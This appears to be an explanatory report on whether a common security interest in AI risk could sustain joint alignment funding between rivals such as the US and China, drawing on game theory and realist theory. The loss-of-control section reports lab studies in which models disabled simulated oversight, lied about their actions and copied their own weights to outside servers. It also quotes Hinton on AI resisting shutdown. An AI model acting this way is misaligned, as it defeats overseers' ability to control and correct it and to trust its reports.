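# Can a shared national-security interest sustain joint funding for AI alignment?

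## The claim and the terms it uses

Some writers on AI policy argue that every country has a long-term strategic interest in reducing AI risks grave enough to threaten national security. They conclude that this common interest could support an international fund for alignment research, even between rivals such as the United States and China. Alignment research is research on making AI systems act as intended and stay under human control.

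Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, made the argument in nearly those words. Fox works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin. He was looking for a safety policy that governments could adopt while the public paid little attention to AI, and proposed a government-backed Global Alignment Fund. He thought countries would have various reasons to join, but that the strategic interest was the one they all shared.

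The argument makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that states share a security interest in AI alignment, which depends on what each stands to lose. The second is that this interest is strong enough to sustain funding year after year, which depends on how governments behave. The first can be true without the second, because a government may sincerely want AI kept under control and still cut funding in a bad year or wait for a richer neighbour to pay. Governments also fund research for prestige or to give their own scientists work, so a joint fund does not by itself prove a common interest.

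### Alignment research

AI alignment research studies how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. This description comes from *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks.

This is hard because developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so it may learn something they did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, describes a simple case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI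 systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers correct more often.

Researchers approach the problem through two questions, set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how people can stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and how they can design systems that do not attempt them. The work can look remote from either question. For example, UK AISI supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, in the hope that developers could then steer training toward safer results. It also supports the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the rules that surround an AI system once it is in use.

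Fox defines alignment research more broadly. He includes research on robustness against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and, more generally, anything that increases society's control over powerful AI and reduces potentially catastrophic risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is similarly broad. It covers testing AI systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and specifying, building and verifying trustworthy ones. The argument for a common interest depends on this broad sense of alignment research.

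### Risks at the level of national security

A national-security-level AI risk is harm from AI on a scale that threatens a state. Fox gives three examples: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics, and loss of control. Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs can be serious without reaching that scale.

This report uses his own example of a cyberattack, in which attackers use AI to strike a developed country's infrastructure and cause a three-day outage. Parts of such an operation already exist. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by an AI developer that an attacker had used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Causing a blackout would still take much more than an intrusion.

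Someone who wants to cause a pandemic but lacks the laboratory skill to engineer one might ask an AI system for help whenever a procedure fails. One result behind this worry is that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. According to the review that reports this result, an attacker would also have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, so it is very uncertain how much such a score raises the real danger.

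Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to outside servers and keep working after its operators try to shut it down. Researchers have produced parts of this behavior in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. Experts disagree about how likely it is, with some finding the scenario implausible and others considering human extinction a plausible outcome.

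Of the three dangers, only loss of control is a failure of alignment in the narrow sense. In the other two, a person wants the harm, and a perfectly obedient system would help cause it. Research can still reduce those dangers by developing safeguards that hold up against determined users. But someone has to apply the safeguards, and users can remove them more easily from models whose weights anyone can download.

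An AI system that escapes control endangers its own makers as well as everyone else, whereas one rival may plan an AI-assisted cyberattack against the other. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that state-sponsored attackers already use AI in their operations. Two rival governments that both list "AI-enabled cyberattack" as a threat may therefore each be referring to attacks by the other.

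### Three meanings of a shared interest

"Shared interest" can mean at least three things. Governments may fear the same outcome. They may rank it equally high among their concerns. Or they may gain from the same remedy, so that research that helps one also helps the other, on terms both can accept.

Relations between the United States and China in November 2026 show that two countries can share a fear without the rest. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new dialogue between the two countries would guard against shared risks, and that he spoke of keeping human judgment in command of the technology. In the same remarks, he warned that "our interests will not always coincide" and that the two countries' approaches would not always converge.

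They might differ, for example, in how they rank the risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group with contributors from abroad, lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks. But it names crime and misuse, the integrity of information, and the failure of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, because these already do harm while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The writers state that they speak for no country, so this is weak evidence about Beijing's priorities, but it does show that people can take loss of control seriously without ranking it first.

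Governments that share a concern may still disagree about the remedy. The measures Bessent described were an exchange of practices for testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but not joint research funding. President Trump, who had agreed to the alert system in September, said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That position is coherent for someone who fears the same accident as his counterpart but expects a particular remedy to disadvantage his own side more.

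For a joint fund, the most important sense of "shared interest" is probably that the countries gain from the same remedy. Whether they rank the problem equally high matters less, since a government can pay for its fifth priority if the price is low. They also need not share the same fear. One country might want alignment research because it fears a catastrophe and another because it wants AI products that work reliably, and both could be content with the same results. But fear alone gives neither a reason to pay for research that it expects to help its rival more.

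### Forms of joint payment

Cooperative funding is any arrangement in which several states pay for research that all of them can use. In a pooled fund, states contribute to one pot, and a single process decides who receives grants. In parallel funding, each state pays its own researchers and exchanges results with the others. Fox leaves open whether governments would set up a "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European physics laboratory that its member states finance together, or choose something more decentralised.

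States can also contribute in kind, by lending computing power or staff, or one state can do the research alone and give the results away. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides could see the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. The paper suggests that a state might do the same with a technique that reliably made AI systems less likely to replicate themselves without human approval, provided the technique revealed nothing sensitive.

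In practice, one programme can combine several of these forms. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in 2025 with public, corporate and charitable partners, is mostly a pooled fund, because UK AISI ran a single application process open to researchers worldwide, subject to due diligence. But under terms set out by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Canada's contribution of up to $1 million supports Canadian research specifically, which is closer to parallel funding under a common name. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* advertises UK AISI experts' time alongside the grants.

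Each form requires something different of a rival. With a pooled fund, the partners must agree on who gets the money, and one country's taxes may go to the other's laboratories. With parallel funding, each country spends its money at home but has to trust that the other is doing the work and sharing its findings. Computing power is awkward to lend because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, the machines that run safety experiments can also develop harmful systems. A gift requires no agreement, but the giver must have something that is both useful to the recipient and safe to disclose.

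The same paper distinguishes coordination from collaboration, which helps in reading official announcements. Bucknall and colleagues define coordination as several parties acknowledging shared viewpoints, or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Collaboration means pursuing shared goals jointly, and cooperation covers both. They concede that scholars do not use these words consistently. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI toward good uses without setting up any joint effort. Their example of collaboration is the US and UK safety institutes' joint testing of an AI model.

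A pooled fund is collaboration under these definitions. Parallel funding begins as coordination and moves toward collaboration as the exchange of results becomes more than a courtesy. Giving results away doesn't quite fit either term, although the paper counts it as cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. This agreement to talk is coordination, which is still some way from a shared budget.

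### What it would mean to sustain the funding

The word "sustain" is easy to satisfy if nobody says what would count as failure. Four tests make it more definite.

- The funders renew the money after the first round. A launch brings publicity and commits nobody beyond a fixed sum, so the second round says more about their motives than the first.
- The money survives a change of government. The claim concerns a long-term interest of the country, and such an interest should outlast the party that happened to be in office when the fund began.
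- The money survives a diplomatic crisis between the partners. For rivals this is the hardest test, because crises are a normal part of the relationship.
- The sum is large enough to matter.

Whether a fund is large depends on what it is compared with. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The British-led fund's initial £15 million was substantial by comparison, and OpenAI, which later gave it $7.5 million, describes it as one of the largest dedicated efforts to fund independent alignment research. Fox, however, compared the $131.5 billion of venture capital that went to AI start-ups in 2024 with worldwide alignment spending of less than $400 million a year, a rough estimate he meant as an upper bound. A fund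 could therefore double alignment spending and still be tiny compared with the AI industry.

The tests provide much better evidence of whether the shared interest is enough to sustain joint funding than of whether that interest exists. A fund can collapse because a finance ministry needed savings, even though the danger to every contributor has not changed. Allies can also pass some of the tests easily. If friendly governments renew a fund without ever having quarrelled, that is little evidence of what would happen between the United States and China.

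People who have thought about the problem hold four views. Some hold that a common danger is enough to sustain joint funding, because an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would spare no country, and even hostile governments will pay to prevent it once each is confident that the other will. Others think rivalry outweighs the danger, because a government competing for AI leadership must also consider what its rival gains, and may prefer no joint research to research that narrows its lead. The third view is that every government, friendly or not, has a reason to let others pay, because published safety research benefits countries that paid nothing for it. The fourth is that friendly states should pool their money and only exchange results with rivals.

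## The case that a common danger is enough

People who think a common danger is enough argue that, for a few AI dangers, self-interest will lead rival governments to pay for the same research, even if they do not become friends. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* gives a short version of this argument. It says that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation is hard to achieve.

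### A fund that few politicians would oppose

Fox started from the premise that the public was paying little attention. This left politicians with much to lose and little to gain by pressing for AI safety, because AI companies were competing for investment and governments wanted to stay ahead of their adversaries. He thought waiting was also risky, because companies could make themselves harder to regulate while few people were watching, for instance by becoming essential to the economy or the armed forces.

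He thought research funding was the thing governments could still agree on, provided they tied it to national security. Preventing engineered pandemics is uncontroversial, so politicians of every party can back a programme to do it, and the programme does not need much public support. The world spends so little on alignment that even a modest increase should pay for promising work that nobody has funded yet. States without frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) could also join, perhaps in exchange for access to other countries' models.

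The last advantage Fox lists matters most for rivals. He thought the fund could set a precedent for cooperation between the United States and China "in the medium term", but he gave this one sentence and did not explain how it would happen. Presumably he meant that officials could learn to work together through a small technical programme on a problem that neither side wants the other to get wrong, before they attempted anything harder.

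He did not assume that the research would succeed. Alignment might turn out to be unsolvable, or not solvable well enough, but he argued that policymakers would need to know this, and that they would learn it from a large, concerted effort that failed. This argument may be stronger for rivals than he made it. A government that learns from its own scientists that nobody can control a very powerful system has less reason to build one first, and it would want its rival to learn the same thing.

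To show how little the fund would cost, Fox did a calculation for 11 countries that had set up AI safety institutes or committed to doing so, including Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. He did not publish every step, but the calculation goes roughly as follows.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combined GDP of the 11 countries | about $60 trillion | Fox's figure |
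| All research and development (R&D), at 3% of GDP | $1.8 trillion | 3% is an assumed average; Fox gives only a range, from 0.65% in India to 4.93% in South Korea |
| Governments' share of that, at 20% | $360 billion | Fox's assumed average |
| 1% of the governments' share | $3.6 billion | Fox's proposal |
| Compared with current world spending of $400 million | nine times as much | Fox's upper bound for current spending |

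Adding $3.6 billion to the current $400 million would multiply spending by ten, which fits his claim of an "almost 10x increase". He reached $3.6 billion by counting only government-funded R&D, though he wrote that the countries would add 1% of their "annual R&D spending". One percent of all R&D in these countries would be $18 billion, or 45 times current spending.

Several of the inputs are guesses, but they could be a good deal wrong and the fund would still multiply the money available for alignment research. The $400 million figure for current spending starts with Stephen McAleese's estimate that philanthropists, industry and academia spend at most $176 million a year on reducing risks from advanced AI. Fox added $100 million for the world's safety institutes, and the remaining $124 million is a margin for error. Without the margin, the fund would be 13 times current spending. If the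 average R&D rate were 2% of GDP instead of 3%, the fund would come to $2.4 billion, which is six times the $400 million.

On the same assumptions, a country with a GDP of $1 trillion would pay about $60 million a year. China is not among the countries Fox names, so his sum is what a group of mostly friendly states could afford. The American economy makes up nearly half of the group's $60 trillion GDP, so the fund would shrink by nearly half if the United States stayed out.

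The AI industry has also grown since he wrote. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), revenues from frontier models rose by over 400% in a year, and investment in AI in 2026 was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. A $3.6 billion fund would therefore be smaller relative to the industry than when he proposed it.

### Which dangers rivals would want to stop together

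Geoffrey Hinton has given the clearest argument for why a government that can afford to fund alignment research would want to, even alongside a rival. Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He said that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and that they will seek more control because it helps with both. Once they are much cleverer than people, he said, they could talk their operators out of switching them off.

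*'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports Hinton's argument that no country wants AI to take over from people, so any country that found a good way to prevent it "would be very happy to share it". This argument is stronger than a general appeal to goodwill because, for this one danger, helping a rival also protects the country that helps. If an AI system built in China escaped human control, Americans would be in danger too, so the United States is safer when Chinese laboratories have the best available methods of control. China is likewise safer when American laboratories have them.

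Hinton compared the cooperation he had in mind to that between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear non-proliferation. The comparison comes from RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, which calls for some caution because RT is a Russian state outlet and the report misstates which Nobel Prize he won. But he had used the analogy before. In a 2023 CNN interview, quoted in BigDATAwire's *AI Threat Like Nuclear Weapons, Hinton Says* (2023), he said that everyone loses a nuclear war and that "it's the same with these things taking over".

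In that interview he also said he had not signed a petition to stop work on AI because people in China would not stop if Americans did, and because it is very hard to verify whether anyone is still working. He therefore relied on the common danger to get rivals to share safety methods, but not to get them to stop. In Shanghai, according to RT, he said that cooperation should be relatively easy for "rational" nations but might be "difficult" for the United States under its current administration. Days earlier, the White House had announced a plan for "global dominance" in AI.

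Hinton's reasoning has a gap as an argument for a joint fund. He suggested that each country do its own research and share the results, which is parallel funding. A government can be glad to share a finished method without agreeing to help pay for finding one. It may well do the research anyway for its own protection, making a joint budget unnecessary, or it may wait for another country to share its results.

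Hinton also counted fewer dangers as common than Fox did. He thought states were unlikely to cooperate over cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons or fake videos, because they use them against each other. Fox put cyberattacks on critical infrastructure first in his list of threats that everyone can agree to prevent. Both can be right if neither government is the attacker, and the scientists who have done most to argue that a common danger is enough have since moved toward that position.

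These scientists meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include leading Chinese and Western researchers, among them Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, they called on states to treat AI safety research as an area for cooperation, separate from the wider competition over AI capabilities. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, financed by many governments and philanthropists so that the research would be independent of any one of them.

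The funds would pay for basic safety research and for verification methods, such as a technique that would let one government confirm a developer's test results without seeing the model or the private data behind it. The scientists hoped that states could eventually use such techniques to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. This gives rivals a second reason to contribute, since the research might help them trust each other in later agreements.

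The published versions differ on how large the funds should become. The target is "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development in the IDAIS version, and a third in the version printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Either would probably be much larger than the fund Fox proposes. A third of the 2024 venture capital he cited, which is only one part of AI spending, would be about $44 billion, or twelve times his $3.6 billion. His point that the fund would be cheap does not apply to a fund that large.

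The scientists held their fifth such dialogue in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They concentrated on misuse by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. They expected people with minimal resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and warned that biological misuse would soon follow. They urged states to recognise such misuse as a common threat and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

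The scientists emphasised attackers outside government, which avoided the problem that a cyberattack on one rival may be the other's policy. Washington and Beijing would both like to keep the tools for such attacks from criminal gangs. But the London statement proposes a smaller financial commitment from them than the Venice one. The English text, which follows the Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), recommends that governments fund "sustained safety research" to strengthen the safeguards against biological misuse, and calls for lasting public investment in defence. It doesn't propose a global fund, and a government could follow every spending recommendation using only national money.

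All these statements come from scientists speaking for themselves. They are good evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on a danger, but weak evidence that their governments will fund work on it. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's Shanghai speech and calls what they shared an "apparent consensus", though agreement at a conference does not commit a government to any funding.

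### How confident each side has to be

Two governments that fear the same outcome may still fail to cooperate because each worries that the other won't. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to cooperate on AI safety, and that the numbers below measure how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
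|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if both cooperate. A government does worst if it cooperates alone, which might mean paying for research and revealing its methods while the rival does neither. Let *p* be the probability that the rival cooperates. A government can then expect a payoff of 4*p* if it cooperates and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it defects. Cooperating is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is greater than two thirds.

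Even in this favourable case, then, a common danger does not guarantee cooperation. Both sides do best to cooperate if each is 80% sure that the other will, but to defect if each is only 50% sure. They would then defect even though neither is greedy or indifferent to the danger and both would have preferred mutual cooperation.

If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 3 to 5, a government that defects can expect 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* at every possible value of *p*. It does better by defecting even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which confidence in the rival's cooperation doesn't help because each side would exploit it. The payoff of 5 could represent the benefit of using the rival's research without paying for it, or the lead a government gains while its rival is occupied with safety.

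Cooperation is possible but fragile in the range between the two games. When the payoff for defecting alone is 3.5, each government must be 80% confident that the other will cooperate, and at 3.9 it must be about 95% confident. A small increase in that payoff therefore greatly increases the trust the arrangement needs.

People who believe in the common danger can also try to raise the payoff for cooperating alone. If a government that does so receives 1 instead of 0, the confidence it needs that the other will cooperate drops from two thirds to one half. A joint fund can probably raise this payoff more easily than an arms treaty can. The partners could pay in instalments, or place their contributions with a third party that releases the money only when everyone has paid, so that nobody risks much by going first. Money is also easy to count, but it is hard to check whether the rival is doing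 the research it promised and sharing what it finds. Verification methods of the kind the scientists asked for in Venice would help with that.

Everything then depends on which game rival governments are actually in.

### Whether a race is worth winning

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, for the most extreme danger, the United States and China are in the first game. They write about superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some Americans want a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build it before China does. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind that proposal but argue that they are reasons to reject it.

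The argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. It also assumes that states understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a state that sees its rival getting close has reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the work is finished. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win. But a rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and the project would probably be too large to hide. If the rival expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

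A state that got through all this could still lose control of what it had built. A system able to defeat every army would threaten its makers as much as anyone else. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the racers' own assumptions make it more likely. Only very fast progress would produce such a lead, and it would leave little time to develop methods of control. A race would also draw money and people away from control research. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever ran it could dominate their own country, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive.

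A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected its rival to. This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma". They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states refrain, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one refrains. Their table gives the 2 to the state that refrains alone, which must be a slip, because refraining would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. If the 2 goes to the state that races alone, as their argument requires, refraining is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11% confident its rival will refrain too. This low threshold is why they claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

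The 11% comes from the invented payoffs, though, and in another example from the same paper, a danger common to both countries fails to produce cooperation. Suppose the United States sees a 90% chance that it could control a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Suppose also that it regards Chinese domination and a loss of control as equally bad. Building then carries a 10% risk of disaster and waiting a 20% risk, so the United States builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint.

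Katzke and Futerman reply that building also risks a war and political upheaval at home. If these raised the total risk of building from 10% to 30%, the United States would wait as long as it was more than 70% sure that China would wait too. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on how dangerous leaders think building is, and experts disagree about the danger.

Later work makes similar arguments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

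The assumptions are more doubtful than the logic. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep pace with each other and no state gains a decisive advantage. That would defeat the argument for a race, but also much of the argument for restraint. States would be left in ordinary competition over a useful technology, and Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

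They also assume that governments value survival more than supremacy. A leader who values being ahead for its own sake may prefer winning the race to mutual restraint, which would turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Officials within a government may also have interests that differ from their country's. The same paper argues that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would gain enormous power at home, so some officials might favour a race that is bad for their country.

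Governments must also understand the danger, and the evidence that they do is mixed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements, includes a call by Xi Jinping for measures "to forestall loss of control". But the analysts in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubt that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by "loss of control" as alignment researchers do.

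Even if every assumption held, showing that a race to build superintelligence is irrational would not show that a government will contribute to a joint research fund. Contributing requires much less trust in a rival than refraining from building does, because a state that refrains alone may lose everything, while a state that pays alone loses some money and still has the research. But failing to cooperate also carries less risk. A state that builds superintelligence while its rival refrains still runs the risks of building it, whereas a state that keeps its money while its rival pays for published research gets the results without those risks.

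### From fear to annual budgets

The best argument for contributing is that it could reduce the contributor's own expected losses. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country $10 trillion, and its share of a joint programme is $500 million a year. Each year's contribution pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. A government that takes the danger at all seriously could easily believe that research does that much. It would then have a reason to pay even if its rival paid less and benefited too.

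A finance ministry can see the $500 million it spends, but it cannot check whether the money has lowered the probability of something that has never happened by one in 20,000. Hospitals and armed forces will also ask for the money, and they can point to results. The officials who worry most about AI usually work in a security agency or a technology ministry, and they have to persuade the finance ministry again every year.

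Public opinion helps them, but perhaps not much. Fox cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of American adults preferred safe AI development to racing for extremely powerful AI, but adds that people did not care enough to put the subject on the political agenda. That indifference suits his plan for launching the fund, which relies on few people objecting. It could also leave the fund with no defenders if a government needs savings in the fund's fifth year.

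Fox expected the public to notice the danger eventually, and in March 2025 he thought a "wake-up moment" was likely within one to three years, perhaps after an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure or the near-escape of an AI agent. Such an event could give the fund the supporters it lacks. It could also send money to national defences or a faster AI race, particularly if each government blamed the other. Fox acknowledged that people might recognise the benefits of AI first, which could make it harder to win support for safety for a time.

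Those who think the common danger is enough therefore need evidence of lasting funding as well as of leaders' fear. They need cases in which a government that feared AI put money for shared research into its regular budget, and kept it there after the alarm had faded and while relations with the other contributors were bad.

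## The case that rivalry outweighs the common danger

A government can take the danger from AI seriously and still refuse to fund research jointly with a rival. No authority stands above states to protect them from each other, and a state that falls behind today may be at its rival's mercy in a later crisis. Each government therefore has reason to consider what its rival would gain from joint research, as well as what it would gain itself. Political scientists call this reasoning realism.

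### Refusing a bargain that helps

Joseph Grieco gave the argument its standard form in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He was answering scholars who thought that states fail to cooperate mainly because they expect each other to cheat, and that international institutions could help by making cheating easier to spot. Grieco thought a state might turn down a bargain even if it were certain that its partner would keep every promise. He described states as "defensive positionalists", meaning that they try above all to stop others from gaining on them. His argument can be written as a formula:

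value of the bargain = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

The number *k* measures how much the state fears falling behind. If *k* is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If *k* is 1, falling one unit further behind hurts as much as losing one unit outright.

Suppose a joint alignment programme gives country A a gain of 3 and country B a gain of 5. If *k* is the weight A puts on the gap between the two gains, the programme is worth 3 − 2*k* to A. A accepts if *k* is below 1.5 and refuses if it is above, even though both countries would gain in absolute terms. By refusing, A gives up 3 units of safety to deny its rival 5.

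Grieco expected *k* to be higher when the partner is an old adversary, when the subject is security instead of trade, when the state's power is already declining, and when the gains are easy to turn into power. Most of these conditions hold between the United States and China. Even between friends, *k* may be above zero. Grieco later studied the trade rules that the United States and the European Community negotiated in the 1970s, and concluded that fear of relative losses had limited cooperation there too.

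A payment can even out an unequal bargain. If B pays A one unit, each ends up with 4, and A accepts however large *k* is. A joint fund could do this by asking the country that expects to benefit more to contribute more. But the greater the fear, the closer to equal the gains have to be. Suppose both countries have a *k* of 10, and each values being ahead as much as it dislikes being behind. Both will then accept only if the payment is between about 0.81 and 1.19, which leaves their gains within about 10% of each other. Nobody can forecast the benefits of research that precisely, so each government could honestly believe that the other was getting the better deal.

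### When relative gains matter less

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and even less when there are more than two competitors.

The payoffs in the previous section show that rivalry can spoil cooperation on a moderate danger while leaving cooperation on an extreme one intact. In the first assurance game, mutual cooperation was worth 4 to each government, while defecting alone was worth 3 and left the rival with 0. A government that values each point of lead over its rival at *k* would add 3*k* to the value of defecting alone, which makes defection the better choice once *k* passes one third. In Katzke and Futerman's race to superintelligence, mutual restraint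 is worth 10 and racing alone only 2, so *k* would have to pass 4 before racing became the better choice. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever mutual cooperation is worth far more than getting ahead.

Adding a third country, C, which takes no part in the programme and gains nothing, illustrates Snidal's point about numbers. If A compares itself with the average of the other two, that average is 2.5, and A's gain of 3 puts it ahead. A should then accept at any value of *k*, because by refusing it would lose ground against C. But if A gives B nine tenths of the weight in its comparison, the others' weighted average gain is 4.5 and A refuses once *k* is above 2, which is not much higher than the limit of 1.5 when B was the only other country. Washington compares itself with Beijing far more than with anyone else, so the presence of other countries probably does little to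 soften this rivalry.

Published research also poses a difficulty. In the example, C gains nothing because it stays outside. If anyone can read the results, C might gain 4 without paying, which would raise the average for the other two to 4.5 and bring A's limit back to only 2. In a related objection, a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, claims that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods among many states, although the evidence it offers is its author's own master's dissertation.

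Robert Powell's reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), explains why states that care only about how well they themselves do would still worry about a rival gaining more. In his model, two states first decide whether to cooperate, and either can later use what it gained to attack the other. If starting a war would leave the attacker worse off, uneven gains do no harm and the states can cooperate. If the attacker could end up better off, the state that gained less would have helped to arm it, and cooperation breaks down.

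Grieco was not persuaded by either reply. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he said that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Powell's condition is still the most useful of these ideas for judging a joint fund, because one can ask whether a rival could later turn a particular piece of research into military force.

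### Whether a lead in AI can become force

A lead in AI seems to meet Powell's condition. State-sponsored attackers already use AI in cyber operations, which cost much less than an invasion, so a state might use even a modest advantage. President Trump evidently thinks of the technology in military terms. The Russian newspaper AiF reported in *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* that he told journalists the chip was the most powerful weapon in the world.

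But a joint fund would pay for alignment research, which is different from a lead in AI. Some of that research would be hard to use against anyone. A test that shows whether a model is hiding its intentions from its operators, for example, protects whoever runs it. However, a method that makes AI agents reliably follow long, complicated orders would also help an army control its drones and hacking tools. If one country has many such systems that it can't yet control reliably, it will gain more military power from the research than its rival will, even though both read the same paper.

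The realist argument against a fund is therefore strongest for research that makes AI more dependable in use, and weaker for research that only detects or limits danger. The two are harder to separate when research meant to detect or limit danger also improves AI capabilities. A government that cannot tell them apart in advance may reasonably treat all of the research as useful to its rival's forces.

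### A national lead as the safeguard

In policy terms, the argument is that a country best protects itself from dangerous AI by staying ahead. Trump has said this many times. In September 2026, when reporters in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) also reports that he said winning would help address the risks. Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he explained why he did not want to combine American and Chinese efforts: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

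By November Trump had changed the word to "SI", his abbreviation for "super intelligence". At a White House briefing on 20 November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to the White House's own summary, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). He said it again on 4 December at a chip factory in Phoenix and added that the United States had a good lead and would keep it, according to the transcript in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026).

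Trump has acknowledged the danger. In Phoenix he also said that the technology "might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it. At the November briefing he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", although KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. So a president who believes in winning may still accept some joint precautions, but in neither remark did he mention paying for research together.

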